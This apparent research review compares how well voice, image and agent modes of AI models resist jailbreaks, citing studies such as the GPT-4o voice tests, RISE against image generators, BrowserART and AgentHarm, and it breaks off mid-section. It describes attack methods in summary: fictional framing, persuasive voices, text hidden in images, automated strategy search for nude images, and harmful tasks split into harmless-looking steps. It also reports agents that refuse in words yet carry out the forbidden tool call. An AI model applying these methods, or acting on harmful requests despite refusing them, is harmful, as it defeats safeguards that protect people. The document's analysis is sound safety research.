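The original ChatGPT voice mode chained three models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026). One model transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply to the transcript, and another model converted the reply to speech. The language model received only text, so its safety training applied much as it would to a typed message. This design lost any information not in the transcript, such as the speaker's tone.

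Advanced Voice Mode, which OpenAI built on GPT-4o in 2024, uses a single model to take in and produce audio, so it can respond to tone, accent and background sounds as well as words. It still works in turns and waits for silence before replying, so it can mistake a short pause for the end of the user's message.

GPT-Live, which replaced Advanced Voice Mode as ChatGPT's default in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time. It passes harder questions to a text model, which at launch was GPT-5.5, and keeps talking while it waits. A harmful answer could therefore come from a failure in either model. In the API version, developers choose the text model, which can come from another company (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API*, 2026).

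### Where text safeguards can fail

Safety training that used mostly text may not cover speech, just as it may not cover the ciphers and less common languages that NIST describes. Speech also varies in ways that text does not, such as accent and background noise.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes running the company's existing text filter on transcripts of the user's speech and the model's reply. If an accent or a noisy room causes a transcription error in an important word, the filter may miss a request that the model interpreted correctly. The filter also has no access to tone or to sounds that the transcript omits.

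A filter for typed chat can check a whole reply before the user sees any of it, but a live voice system starts speaking before the reply is complete. Its filter therefore has to work from a partial transcript and may act only after the model has said something harmful. GPT-Live's safeguards check the conversation as it unfolds and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call.

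Little of the evidence for these weaknesses is numerical. While testing GPT-4o, OpenAI saw "anecdotal evidence" that poor sound quality, background noise and echoes made the model less safe. Interrupting the model while it spoke had a similar effect. The GPT-4o system card gives no rates for either.

Accents and types of voice have made less difference. OpenAI tried 27 English voices from speakers in a wide range of countries and found no variation in how consistently GPT-4o refused. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants on wearable devices, tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with different voices and apparent ages. The share of unsafe replies stayed between 68.3% and 72.1%, with no significant difference between any two voices.

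### The 2024 tests of GPT-4o

In *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024) played computer-generated speech to a phone running the ChatGPT app. They used 30 forbidden questions, five in each of six areas such as fraud and hate speech, and judged the replies by hand. The table gives their success rates and the counts those rates imply.

| What ChatGPT was asked aloud | Successes | ASR |
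|---|---|---|
| The plain question | 7 of 30 | 23.3% |
| The question inside a known text jailbreak | 5 of 150 | 3.3% |
| The question inside a short fictional story | 70 of 90 | 77.8% |

The text jailbreaks worked less often than asking the forbidden questions directly. ChatGPT refused most of them even when the question was a harmless sum, so OpenAI had probably trained the system to recognise the jailbreaks. They were also badly suited to speech. They took 171 seconds to read out on average, compared with about eight for the fictional prompts, and ChatGPT sometimes replied during a pause, before the forbidden question had come up. The 3.3% success rate therefore partly reflects how awkward the text jailbreaks were to deliver aloud.

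The 77.8% rate shows that ChatGPT's voice mode was easy to jailbreak with fiction. Shen and colleagues did not type the same stories into ChatGPT, so the rate cannot be compared with one for text.

Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) did compare the two in *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o*. They took 40 requests from AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, and rewrote each one with four automated attacks. The attacks were GCG and AutoDAN, which are optimised against another model; PAP, the one-shot persuasion attack that Franco also used; and BAP, which rewrites the request in several steps. They then converted the originals and the rewrites, 200 prompts in total, to speech.

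| Version of the request | Successes in text | Successes in speech |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| GCG | 1 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| AutoDAN | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| PAP | 35 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| BAP | 36 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| All versions | 76 of 200 (38%) | 66 of 200 (33%) |

According to the paper's abstract, audio "opens up new attack vectors". Spoken jailbreaks worked, but slightly less often than typed ones. GCG and AutoDAN failed in speech partly because their prompts can contain symbols that are lost when read aloud. PAP and BAP prompts are closer to ordinary conversation, so they were nearly as effective in speech.

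The small gap that remains may not reflect greater robustness. In the speech tests, ChatGPT sometimes agreed to help but asked for more details. The testers sent only one message, but an attacker who supplied those details might have succeeded. Ying and colleagues also used the ChatGPT app for speech but OpenAI's API for most of their text tests, so the app's own safeguards could have blocked some spoken attacks.

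Both studies probably tested the older chained system. They ran in May and June 2024, when OpenAI had released GPT-4o with text output only. In August, the system card still described Advanced Voice Mode as a "limited alpha". Shen and colleagues believed they were testing GPT-4o's direct handling of audio, but their plain questions succeeded at exactly the same rate in all three voices they tried, as one would expect if a transcriber had converted the speech to text before GPT-4o received it. If so, the two studies provide little evidence about models that take in audio directly.

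OpenAI compared GPT-4o's safety in text and speech by converting its existing text safety tests to speech. The model avoided unsafe replies 95% of the time in text and 93% in speech, while its over-refusal rate barely changed. The system card does not give the number of prompts, so the difference could be chance. OpenAI also acknowledges that computer-generated speech may not represent the intonation, background noise and overlapping voices of real conversations.

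### Separating speech from tone of voice

In January 2026, Yu, Jin and colleagues published *Now You Hear Me*, a larger study of models that take in audio directly. They started with an existing text jailbreak that hides a request inside a story. A speech generator read the same prompts in a neutral voice and in five persuasive speaking styles, and GPT-4o judged the replies. The requests came from AdvBench and two smaller sets, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct.

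The paper's main comparison is between the text version and whichever speaking style worked best on each set of requests. GPT-4o Realtime's ASR rose from 44.42% in text to 57.88% in speech on AdvBench, and from 40.00% to 66.67% on JailbreakBench. This comparison changes both the channel and the tone of voice, and it gives the attacker five chances to find a good spoken version but only one in text. The neutral readings, which the paper reports separately, come closer to changing the channel alone.

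| Model and set of requests | Text | Neutral speech | Best of five styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime, AdvBench | 44.42% | 48.07% | 57.88% |
| GPT-4o Realtime, JailbreakBench | 40.00% | 47.33% | 66.67% |
| GPT-4o Realtime, MaliciousInstruct | 43.00% | 49.00% | 55.00% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, AdvBench | 86.15% | 84.03% | 88.65% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, JailbreakBench | 84.00% | 88.00% | 88.33% |
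| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MaliciousInstruct | 73.00% | 90.00% | 92.00% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, AdvBench | 98.85% | 56.15% | 84.64% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, JailbreakBench | 76.67% | 62.33% | 70.33% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MaliciousInstruct | 93.00% | 66.00% | 86.00% |

Speech alone has at most a small effect on GPT-4o. Switching from text to neutral speech accounts for only about a quarter of the rise on AdvBench and JailbreakBench. Across all 920 requests, the switch raised the ASR from about 43% to 48%. A gap that large would arise by chance only a few times in a hundred, but two small repeats did not reproduce it. In one, human speakers recorded 20 requests, and GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10 in text and 9 in plain speech. In the other, a different speech generator read 50 requests, and the numbers were 23 and 22.

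The effect of tone is better supported. Choosing the best of five styles exaggerates it, but all five had a higher ASR than the neutral voice on AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The average ASR across the styles was 55.7% on AdvBench and 60.1% on JailbreakBench, about 8 and 13 points above neutral speech. But on MaliciousInstruct, the average was no higher than for the neutral voice. Tone also had little effect without a jailbreak. When Yu and colleagues read out plain JailbreakBench requests, an urgent voice raised GPT-4o's ASR only from 1.0% to 1.6%.

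Gemini 2.0 Flash was so easy to jailbreak with text on two of the three sets that speech could add little. The rise on MaliciousInstruct was large, but its exact size is uncertain because the paper gives the best spoken result as 86% in one table and 92% in another.

Qwen2.5-Omni had a lower attack success rate (ASR) in speech than in text, but this is not a sign of better safety training. The model refused in only 13% of the failed spoken attempts. In the other 87%, it stopped too early, repeated itself or did both. A more capable version that handled speech reliably might give harmful answers more often, even if it were just as willing to refuse. The size of Qwen's drop is also unclear, since the paper lists its ASR for neutral speech on AdvBench as 56.15% in one place and 80.3% in another. The two figures for GPT-4o, 48.07% and 48.6%, are close.

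The paper's headline figure, a 98.26% success rate against Gemini, comes from a different experiment, in which an attack called AdvWave revised its spoken prompts over 30 rounds. The abstract compares this result with text attacks, but the matching baseline was the same attack in a standard voice, which already succeeded 89.61% of the time. The experiment supports the finding about tone but doesn't test whether models are more vulnerable to speech than to text.

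### Wider benchmarks of speech and text

Researchers have since built larger tests, which *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) groups by what they change. Some convert known text jailbreaks to speech to test whether training on text carries over. Others alter the sound itself, such as its pitch, speed, accent or emotion. AJailBench does both. A high attack success rate on altered sound does not by itself show that a model is weaker in speech than in text, because the attacker has an extra method that is unavailable in text.

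*StyleBreak* (2025) reports markedly higher success rates for its audio attacks than for text ones. Its method changes the voice, but it also rewrites the request in more emotional language and learns which style to try next. The result therefore shows what a determined attacker can do with audio, but it does not isolate the effect of speech.

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest matched comparison. It presents each harmful request as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied speakers and background sounds. The safety tests include 8,708 plain harmful requests and 2,756 jailbreaks, counting English and Chinese versions. Models refused harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, which agrees with the small effect of neutral speech on GPT-4o. Jailbreaks spread over several messages weakened refusals in both speech and text.

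Speech did cause other failures, though these were not jailbreaks. Models often protected secrets such as account numbers less well when the conversation was spoken. They also did badly when the words were harmless and only the sound revealed a risk, as when a child asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb. Leading models could usually tell that the speaker was a child if asked, and they responded properly if the prompt stated it in writing. But they tended to answer the spoken question as if an adult had asked it, even though Wang and colleagues had reminded them beforehand that the speaker and setting might matter.

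A model's safety may depend on whether it replies in text or speech, as well as on the form of the request. In *Safety for Whom?*, the open model Baichuan-Omni gave unsafe replies 66.2% of the time when it answered in text and 72.9% when it answered in speech. Two other models, MiniCPM and VITA, showed little difference. Both use a separate module to produce speech, whereas Baichuan-Omni generates the text and audio of its answer in the same process. Three models are too few to establish that this design is the cause.

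### New voice modes and the ones they replaced

OpenAI compared both versions of GPT-Live with the corresponding versions of Advanced Voice Mode. One set of prompts came from recordings that users had agreed to share, and the other used computer-generated speech to cover rare and difficult cases. The table shows the share of replies that met OpenAI's policies, with Advanced Voice Mode first in each pair.

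| Category | Full model, users' prompts | Full model, synthetic prompts | Mini model, users' prompts | Mini model, synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 74% → 97% | 63% → 97% | 60% → 94% | 63% → 97% |
| Self-harm | 89% → 96% | 72% → 98% | 81% → 92% | 71% → 96% |
| Sexual content | 96% → 97% | 76% → 97% | 97% → 95% | 85% → 95% |
| Mental health | 90% → 90% | 57% → 84% | 78% → 84% | 47% → 81% |
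| Personal data | 96% → 96% | 90% → 97% | 95% → 95% | 79% → 97% |
| Emotional reliance | 88% → 82% | 72% → 91% | 78% → 78% | 72% → 89% |
| Hate | not tested | 87% → 100% | not tested | 82% → 98% |
| Gore | not tested | 61% → 97% | not tested | 80% → 96% |

The only two declines were on users' prompts, in emotional reliance for the full model and sexual content for the mini model. OpenAI found neither statistically significant. The full model's failure rate on users' prompts about illicit behaviour, the category closest to most jailbreak tests, fell from 26% to 3%.

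As in its text tests, OpenAI chose cases that the older model handled badly, which favours GPT-Live in the comparison. GPT-Live could also pass hard questions to a text model during the tests, so the scores do not separate its safety from the text model's. A developer who connects GPT-Live to another company's model cannot assume the same results.

These results also do not measure how often jailbreaks succeed. Some of the users' prompts include persistent attempts to steer the model towards unsafe replies, but the card does not score them separately. OpenAI had red teamers attack the model without its surrounding safeguards, including with altered audio. It reports that its fixes held up in later rounds, but does not publish how often the attacks succeeded. The results are good evidence that GPT-Live handles difficult requests better than its predecessor, but weaker evidence that it resists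 deliberate attacks better.

Alibaba's voice models show a similar pattern. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) reports that the new model scored higher than version 3.0 on two safety tests, rising from 91.80% to 94.99% and from 83.49% to 90.57%. The developers also tested it with repeated questioning and targeted prompting, which is closer to a jailbreak. An automatic judge passed 92% of its sessions, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2. The report does not compare this result with version 3.0, so it does not show whether the new model resists such pressure better or worse than its predecessor.

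### Voice products that run an older model

A voice product can also differ from its text version because the two run different models. In April, Willison (2026) noted that ChatGPT's voice mode gave April 2024 as the end of its training data, which suggested a model from the GPT-4o era. A model's statements about itself are unreliable, but Willison repeated the point in July after several weeks of early access to GPT-Live. TechRadar also reported that the earlier voice mode was less smart than the text version. People who spoke to ChatGPT in early 2026 were therefore using a model roughly two years older than the one that answered typed messages.

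The evidence that OpenAI's voice models are older and less capable is stronger than the evidence that they are smaller, since OpenAI does not publish their sizes. GPT-Live narrowed the gap by passing hard questions to a newer text model, but its voice model alone is still less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to its system card.

An older model is not always easier to jailbreak. In the Appen study, GPT-4o gave fewer harmful answers to picture prompts than GPT-5 did. A less capable model's harmful answers may also be less useful. But an older model lacks any safety training that the developer has introduced since, such as the training behind GPT-6 Astra's much better scores. Willison and TechRadar wrote about ability, so their observations don't show which effect was larger in ChatGPT.

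OpenAI kept both older voice modes available when it launched GPT-Live, so testers could compare the jailbreak robustness of all three directly. In OpenAI's demonstrations, the chained mode and GPT-Live both used GPT-5.5 Instant as the text model. A tester could type a set of jailbreaks to GPT-5.5 Instant and then speak them to the chained mode to measure the effect of transcription. Speaking them to GPT-Live would add the effect of a model that takes in audio directly, and speaking them to Advanced Voice Mode would show whether GPT-Live resists them better than the older mode does.

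## Image input

A language model that accepts images can receive a harmful request in an image as well as in text. Early models were easy to jailbreak with pictures of words, but the newer models in the Appen study were about as vulnerable to typed prompts as to image prompts. The most recent reports of a regression concern image generators, which turn a typed description into a picture. White Circle, a security firm, found that new generators from Google and OpenAI produced forbidden nude images about twice as often as their predecessors, though the published details leave the size of the increase uncertain.

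### How a language model reads a picture

In a common design, a separate neural network called a vision encoder divides the picture into small squares and turns each square into a vector (a list of numbers). Another layer converts these vectors into the kind the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and the typed prompt as one sequence.

Developers often add image input to a finished text model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests. The model learned this from typed examples, and a picture of a sentence produces different vectors from the same sentence in type. It may therefore understand a harmful request in a picture well enough to answer it without recognising that it should refuse. Training on pictures can also weaken refusals of typed requests, especially if the training consists only of helpful answers.

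An attacker can write the harmful request inside the picture and keep the typed part neutral. In 2023, Gong and colleagues introduced FigStep, an attack of this kind that succeeded on most attempts against the open models they tested. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted pictures, describes the same risk. A filter that searches typed text for known jailbreaks cannot read a picture, so OpenAI turned known jailbreaks into screenshots and tested the model on those.

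Another attack pairs a picture of something dangerous with a typed question that is harmless by itself. The harm appears only when the model combines the two, so a filter that checks each part separately can miss it.

An attacker can also make small changes to the pixels of an ordinary picture, calculated to make a harmful answer more likely. A person may not notice them. Calculating the changes normally requires the model's weights, so this mainly threatens models that anyone can download, unless the altered picture also works on other models.

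### Whether pictures are still a weak point

In the Appen study, the gap between image and text prompts nearly closed in three of the four model families. Alibaba's newer model resisted image prompts better than its predecessor, but the newer GPT and Claude models resisted them less well than theirs.

Comparing model generations cannot show how much of a change in robustness comes from adding image input. Gemma 3, for example, gained image input along with a larger size and new training. A cleaner test would compare a vision model with the text model it was built from. Giving both models the same text prompts would show whether the added training had weakened refusals, and repeating the requests as images would show the effect of image input itself.

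### White Circle's test of image generators

Companies usually protect an image generator with a filter on the prompt, another on the finished picture, and training that discourages the model from drawing forbidden content. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) attacked these combined systems with typed prompts, so their results do not show how the generators respond to an uploaded photograph, such as one of a real person whom a user wants shown undressed.

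RISE is an adaptive attack that searches for general strategies instead of rewriting one prompt at a time. The attacker was a version of Qwen3-32B with its refusals removed, much like the one Franco used against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. It wrote a strategy and then prompts based on it, and a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the resulting pictures. The search kept and varied the strategies whose best pictures scored highest. After 2,500 requests to a generator, the testers froze the five best strategies and used them for another 1,500 requests.

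The researchers sent each prompt three times and counted it as successful if any attempt produced a forbidden picture, so the 1,500 requests amount to about 500 prompts per generator. Team members checked the pictures that Gemini flagged and confirmed only those they considered explicit. The table shows the results for nude images in this final stage.

| Generator | Prompts flagged by Gemini | Prompts confirmed by people |
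|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 5.1% | 3.3% |

DALL·E 3, a model from 2023, had the highest attack success rate, which Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) attributed to ChatGPT in its headline. The much newer GPT-Image-2 had a quarter of that rate.

The human check matters because image detectors make many mistakes. NudeNet, a detector common in earlier studies, missed most of the images that people judged explicit. It also counted an earlier attack, RPG-RT, as successful on 17 of 33 prompts to DALL·E 3. When Kharlapenko and colleagues rescored that run with Gemini and their stricter criteria, they found only three violations in 990 requests.

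### The newer generators

White Circle tested newer generators after finishing the preprint. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*, which relies on a report by Startup Fortune, says the attack success rate rose from 9.5% on Nano Banana 2 to 20.7% on Nano Banana 2.1, and from 3.3% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 to 7.8% on GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. GPT-Image-2.5-Flare was still harder to attack than DALL·E 3. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* also reports that White Circle found both companies' newer systems clearly easier to bypass.

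If White Circle sent about 500 prompts to each newer generator too, chance variation among the prompts alone would rarely produce gaps this large. But the outcome also depends on which strategies the search happens to find, and the results of Mitra's repeated searches against Gemma 2 varied widely. Kharlapenko and colleagues describe repeated searches only for a generator they ran themselves, so one lucky search could explain part of either increase.

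The older figures count only pictures that people confirmed. EURweb says the criteria were calibrated against human reviewers, but doesn't make clear whether anyone checked the newer pictures by hand. If the newer figures are Gemini's alone, they should be compared with Gemini's figures for the older generators, which would give increases from 15.8% to 20.7% for Google and from 5.1% to 7.8% for OpenAI. Human reviewers confirmed about 60% of the successes that Gemini flagged for Nano Banana 2 and 65% for GPT-Image-2. At those rates, the newer generators would have confirmed success rates of about 12% and 5%, close enough to their predecessors' rates that the differences could be due to chance.

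Kharlapenko and colleagues found that strategies from one search can give a later search a head start, so the newer generators would look worse if White Circle began with strategies that had worked on the older ones. They also tested GPT-Image-2 on its default moderation setting. OpenAI also offers a much more permissive setting, so a fair comparison would need to test Flare on the default too.

The two reported increases are worth replicating carefully, but they are weaker evidence than the preprint's own results. According to Infobae, White Circle plans to release its attack code, which would let others run the search on both versions. It will withhold the strategies and prompts it found, so outsiders could not repeat the exact attacks.

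White Circle also has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. Its *AI Safety for Creative Tools* advertises testing and protection for generative AI systems, and its founder, Denis Shilov, wants governments to require independent safety tests. Watson reports that neither OpenAI nor Google initially answered Ars Technica's questions about the findings.

### OpenAI's results for the same models

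OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports no significant increase in forbidden images compared with ChatGPT Images 2.0, which corresponds to GPT-Image-2. OpenAI tested both 2.5 models, the faster Flare and the more precise Sunburst, against 2.0 by sending a fixed set of adversarial prompts to its complete system, including the filters.

| Outcome for sexual prompts | Images 2.0 | 2.5 Flare | 2.5 Sunburst |
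|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture | 10.4% | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| Blocked | 87.6% | 84.5% | 89.1% |
| Forbidden picture shown | 2.07% | 1.04% | 0.52% |

These percentages are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, of which four produced a forbidden picture on Images 2.0, two on Flare and one on Sunburst. These counts are too small to establish an improvement, and OpenAI does not claim a significant one. Across all categories, the share of forbidden pictures shown fell from 1.64% for Images 2.0 to 1.41% for Flare and 1.09% for Sunburst, but these differences were not significant either.

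OpenAI's and White Circle's results could both be right. OpenAI used stored prompts, which can miss a weakness that a fresh search finds, as in Mitra's study of Gemma. OpenAI also tested ChatGPT's safeguards, while White Circle used the API, where the safeguards may differ.

The card also shows that the filters stopped more than four-fifths of the sexual prompts and that few of the rest produced a forbidden picture. A small fault in a filter could therefore raise the attack success rate without any change in the generator. White Circle's test cannot show whether the filters or the generator caused an increase.

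White Circle suggests that more capable generators may be better at following unusual instructions, or that developers may have prioritized capability over safeguards. Watson notes that neither explanation has been proven. Google claims that Nano Banana 2.1 outperforms its earlier models in every area, according to 24tv.ua's *Новое поколение Nano Banana устраняет самую большую проблему*, but a general gain in quality does not show that the model follows disguised requests more readily.

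### Violence and self-injury

The preprint also contains evidence of a possible regression from DALL·E 3 to GPT-Image-2. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran RISE on four other kinds of forbidden picture. In most cases, they estimated the true success rate by multiplying Gemini's rate by the share of flagged pictures that people confirmed in a sample.

| Forbidden content | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|
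| Nudity | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 7.4% |

GPT-Image-2 resisted requests for nudity much better than DALL·E 3 but did worse on self-injury and graphic violence. The testers used Qwen3-32B as the attacker against GPT-Image-2 but switched to GPT-4.1 for DALL·E 3, where Qwen had found too few violations in those last two categories. The switch probably narrowed the gap between the generators, since it was meant to get more violations from DALL·E 3.

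These judgements are less reliable than those for nudity. Reviewers often disagreed about whether a picture broke the rules, for instance when a red liquid might have been blood. A better generator may also draw wounds more convincingly, which would turn a borderline picture into a clear violation even if the safeguards were equally strict. The preprint gives no comparable results for GPT-Image-1, which came between the two models, so the decline cannot be attributed to a particular release.

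OpenAI has since released newer models than those in these tests. PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing* dates Images 2.5 to 8 September 2026 and its successor, Images 2.6, to 4 November.

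## Browsing, computer use and other agent modes

An agent can use tools to click through a website or send an email, as well as write answers. In most matched tests, the same model refuses harmful requests less often as an agent than as a chatbot. There is much less evidence that newer agents are easier to misuse than older ones. The clearest cases date from 2024, when one jailbreak led Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to do more of the harmful work requested than their predecessors did.

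### What changes when a model acts

Agent software gives the model a goal, a list of tools and the contents of the screen, as text or a screenshot. The model replies with a command, such as a click or a search. The software runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and prompts the model again. This repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit.

A written refusal prevents harm in a chat, where the harm lies in the text, but an agent can write a refusal and still issue the harmful command. During an agent task, the original request also becomes a small part of a long conversation full of web pages and earlier actions.

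A harmful task can consist of steps that each look ordinary, such as login attempts that together amount to guessing a stranger's password. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from such sequences. The attacks succeeded 73.63% of the time against Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but it was running Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, so the figure is not a result for a Claude model.

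Some agent benchmarks measure harm that the user never asked for. *SEAM* (2026) tests whether an agent can combine two harmless facts to notice an everyday hazard, such as an allergy. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports a 73.0% "attack success rate" for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its users' instructions were also harmless. These benchmarks measure an agent's care and judgement, not its resistance to jailbreaks. Prompt injection is another separate problem, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers it in a different section from malicious computer use.

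### BrowserART and AgentHarm

*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for browser agents. About half involve writing and spreading harmful content, and the rest harmful actions on a website. Each task has a chat version with nearly the same wording. For most tasks, the testers built imitation websites so the agents could do no real damage. GPT-4o judged the results. The paper later appeared at a machine learning conference as *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*.

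The table shows how many of the 100 tasks each model attempted. For the last column, people rewrote the requests that the agent had at first refused.

| Model | Chat | Chat, after a long web page | Browser agent | Browser agent, with rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 8 | 74 | 98 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8 | 7 | 67 | 99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 8 | 25 | 65 |
| o1-mini | 5 | 1 | 24 | 84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 0 | 22 | 70 |
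| o1-preview | 4 | 3 | 13 | 63 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2 | 1 | 11 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 1 | 10 | 73 |

Every model attempted more of the tasks as an agent than in chat, though the last three attempted only eight or nine more. The agents were easy to jailbreak with rewritten requests, but the rewrites gave the attacker a second try, so the plain requests are the fairer comparison with chat.

Retries may explain part of the gap even on plain requests. In the published logs, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview refused two to five times in a row and then acted, apparently because the software kept prompting them for the next step. The chatbot had only one chance to comply. As an illustration, a model with a 12% chance of complying at each of ten independent steps would comply at least once 72% of the time, close to GPT-4o's 74%, though real steps are not independent. Ending the task at the first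 refusal might close much of the gap without any change to the model.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) tested agents on harmful tasks that each need several simulated tools. The benchmark has 110 basic tasks, or 440 with variations. Its harm score gives partial credit for each part of a task the agent completes, so it measures skill as well as willingness. Without any jailbreak, GPT-4o refused 48.9% of tasks and had a harm score of 48.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%, while Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% and scored 82.2%.

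The testers also wrote chat versions of some tasks. The table compares refusal rates, first for plain requests and then for requests that use a fixed jailbreak template.

| Model | Plain, agent | Plain, chat | Jailbreak, agent | Jailbreak, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% | 90.9% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% | 68.2% | 100% |
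| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% | 29.5% | 72.7% |

These percentages are all consistent with a set of 44 tasks, so the gap on plain requests would be only three tasks for each Claude model. With the jailbreak, the gap is much larger for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and unchanged for GPT-4o, while Claude 3 Haiku refused more often as an agent than as a chatbot. Testing only plain requests would therefore have made the Claude agents look almost as safe as the chatbots.

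### Later comparisons with chat

Other researchers have found similar gaps. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a web agent that complied with 46.6% of malicious tasks, all of which the underlying model refused in chat. In another study it covers, putting a model inside a coding agent multiplied the attack success rate by 1.6 on average.

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave AgentHarm's tasks to eight openly available models and changed the setting one step at a time to find the point at which refusals drop. The table averages their results across the models.

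| Setting | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 92% |
| System prompt encourages tool use, but there are no tools | 94% |
| Tools are available, but the model should answer in words | 77% |
| Tools are available and the model should use them | 53% |

The third row uses the version of the test without a conflicting instruction to call a tool. Describing the model as an agent had little effect. Refusals fell once real tools were available, and again when the prompt told the model to use them. The total drop ranged from 15.5 points for Gemma 4 12B to 84.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

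The size of the drop depends heavily on the test. Rodríguez and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 9.6% of tasks when it had tools and was told to use them. Andriushchenko and colleagues had found that the same model refused 93.9% as an agent, but they gave it different instructions and used a model to identify refusals. Rodríguez and colleagues instead checked whether the agent had called one of the task's tools, so a harmless-looking first search may have counted as compliance.

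In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on matched requests with and without tools, in fields such as finance and healthcare. Their main finding is that 10% to 52% of the harmful requests a model refused in chat led to a harmful tool call. This figure counts requests on which the model did worse with tools but omits those on which it did better, so the second and third columns below give a fuller picture.

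| Model | Not refused in chat | Harmful tool call | Harmful tool call, if refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% |

Three of the five models made harmful tool calls less often than they failed to refuse in chat. The two rates are not fully comparable, since a chat answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, and a model with tools can also give harmful help in words. Command R made few harmful tool calls partly because it rarely used tools. The study is good evidence that a model may refuse a request in chat but still carry it out with tools, but weaker evidence that agent mode is less safe overall.

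In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six newer commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them sometimes refused in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. Even in the roughly 4,500 jailbreak runs where the system prompt stressed safety, this happened 219 times, or in about 5% of runs. Some of these refusals may simply have reported a block, because in a third of the runs separate software blocked forbidden calls and told the model so. The models had tools in every run, so the study does not compare agents with chatbots.

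### Why refusals may not carry over to actions

Kumar and colleagues suggest two causes: agents work with much longer inputs than most safety training covers, and safety training contains few harmful browser tasks. They tested the first by placing a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens (words or word fragments) before each chat request. This raised the number of harmful answers only for Gemini, from five to eight. Length alone therefore explains little of the gap, although a long record of the agent's own actions could affect the model differently from an unrelated page.

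Work on the models' internals suggests that they still detect the harm. Rodríguez and colleagues could reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the numbers a model computes while processing them, with or without tools. But with tools, the internal signal of harm had to be much stronger before the model refused. GCG, the attack that adds optimised text to a prompt, also overcame refusals more often and in fewer steps when the model had tools.

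Gupta and colleagues measured a related signal linked to refusal. It was weaker with tools in four of their five models, and a weaker signal predicted harmful tool calls in all five. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the harmful calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all. The signal is therefore only part of the explanation.

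Reminding models to refuse often helps, as expected if they detect harm but don't act on it. A short instruction to refuse malicious requests raised GPT-4o's refusal rate on AgentHarm from 48.9% to 82.6%. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, a system prompt that stressed safety cut the share of chat refusals that turned into harmful calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3.

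*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports a larger effect from adding a safety check and an explicit option to refuse. The refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from zero to over 90% for both GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-4o refused about half of AgentHarm's tasks without these additions, so the starting rate of zero probably depends on the paper's initial setup, which had no refusal mechanism. The identical starting rates also don't show whether GPT-5 is a safer agent than GPT-4o.

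### Newer agents compared with older ones

AgentHarm includes three pairs of successive models. The first figure in each pair belongs to the older model.

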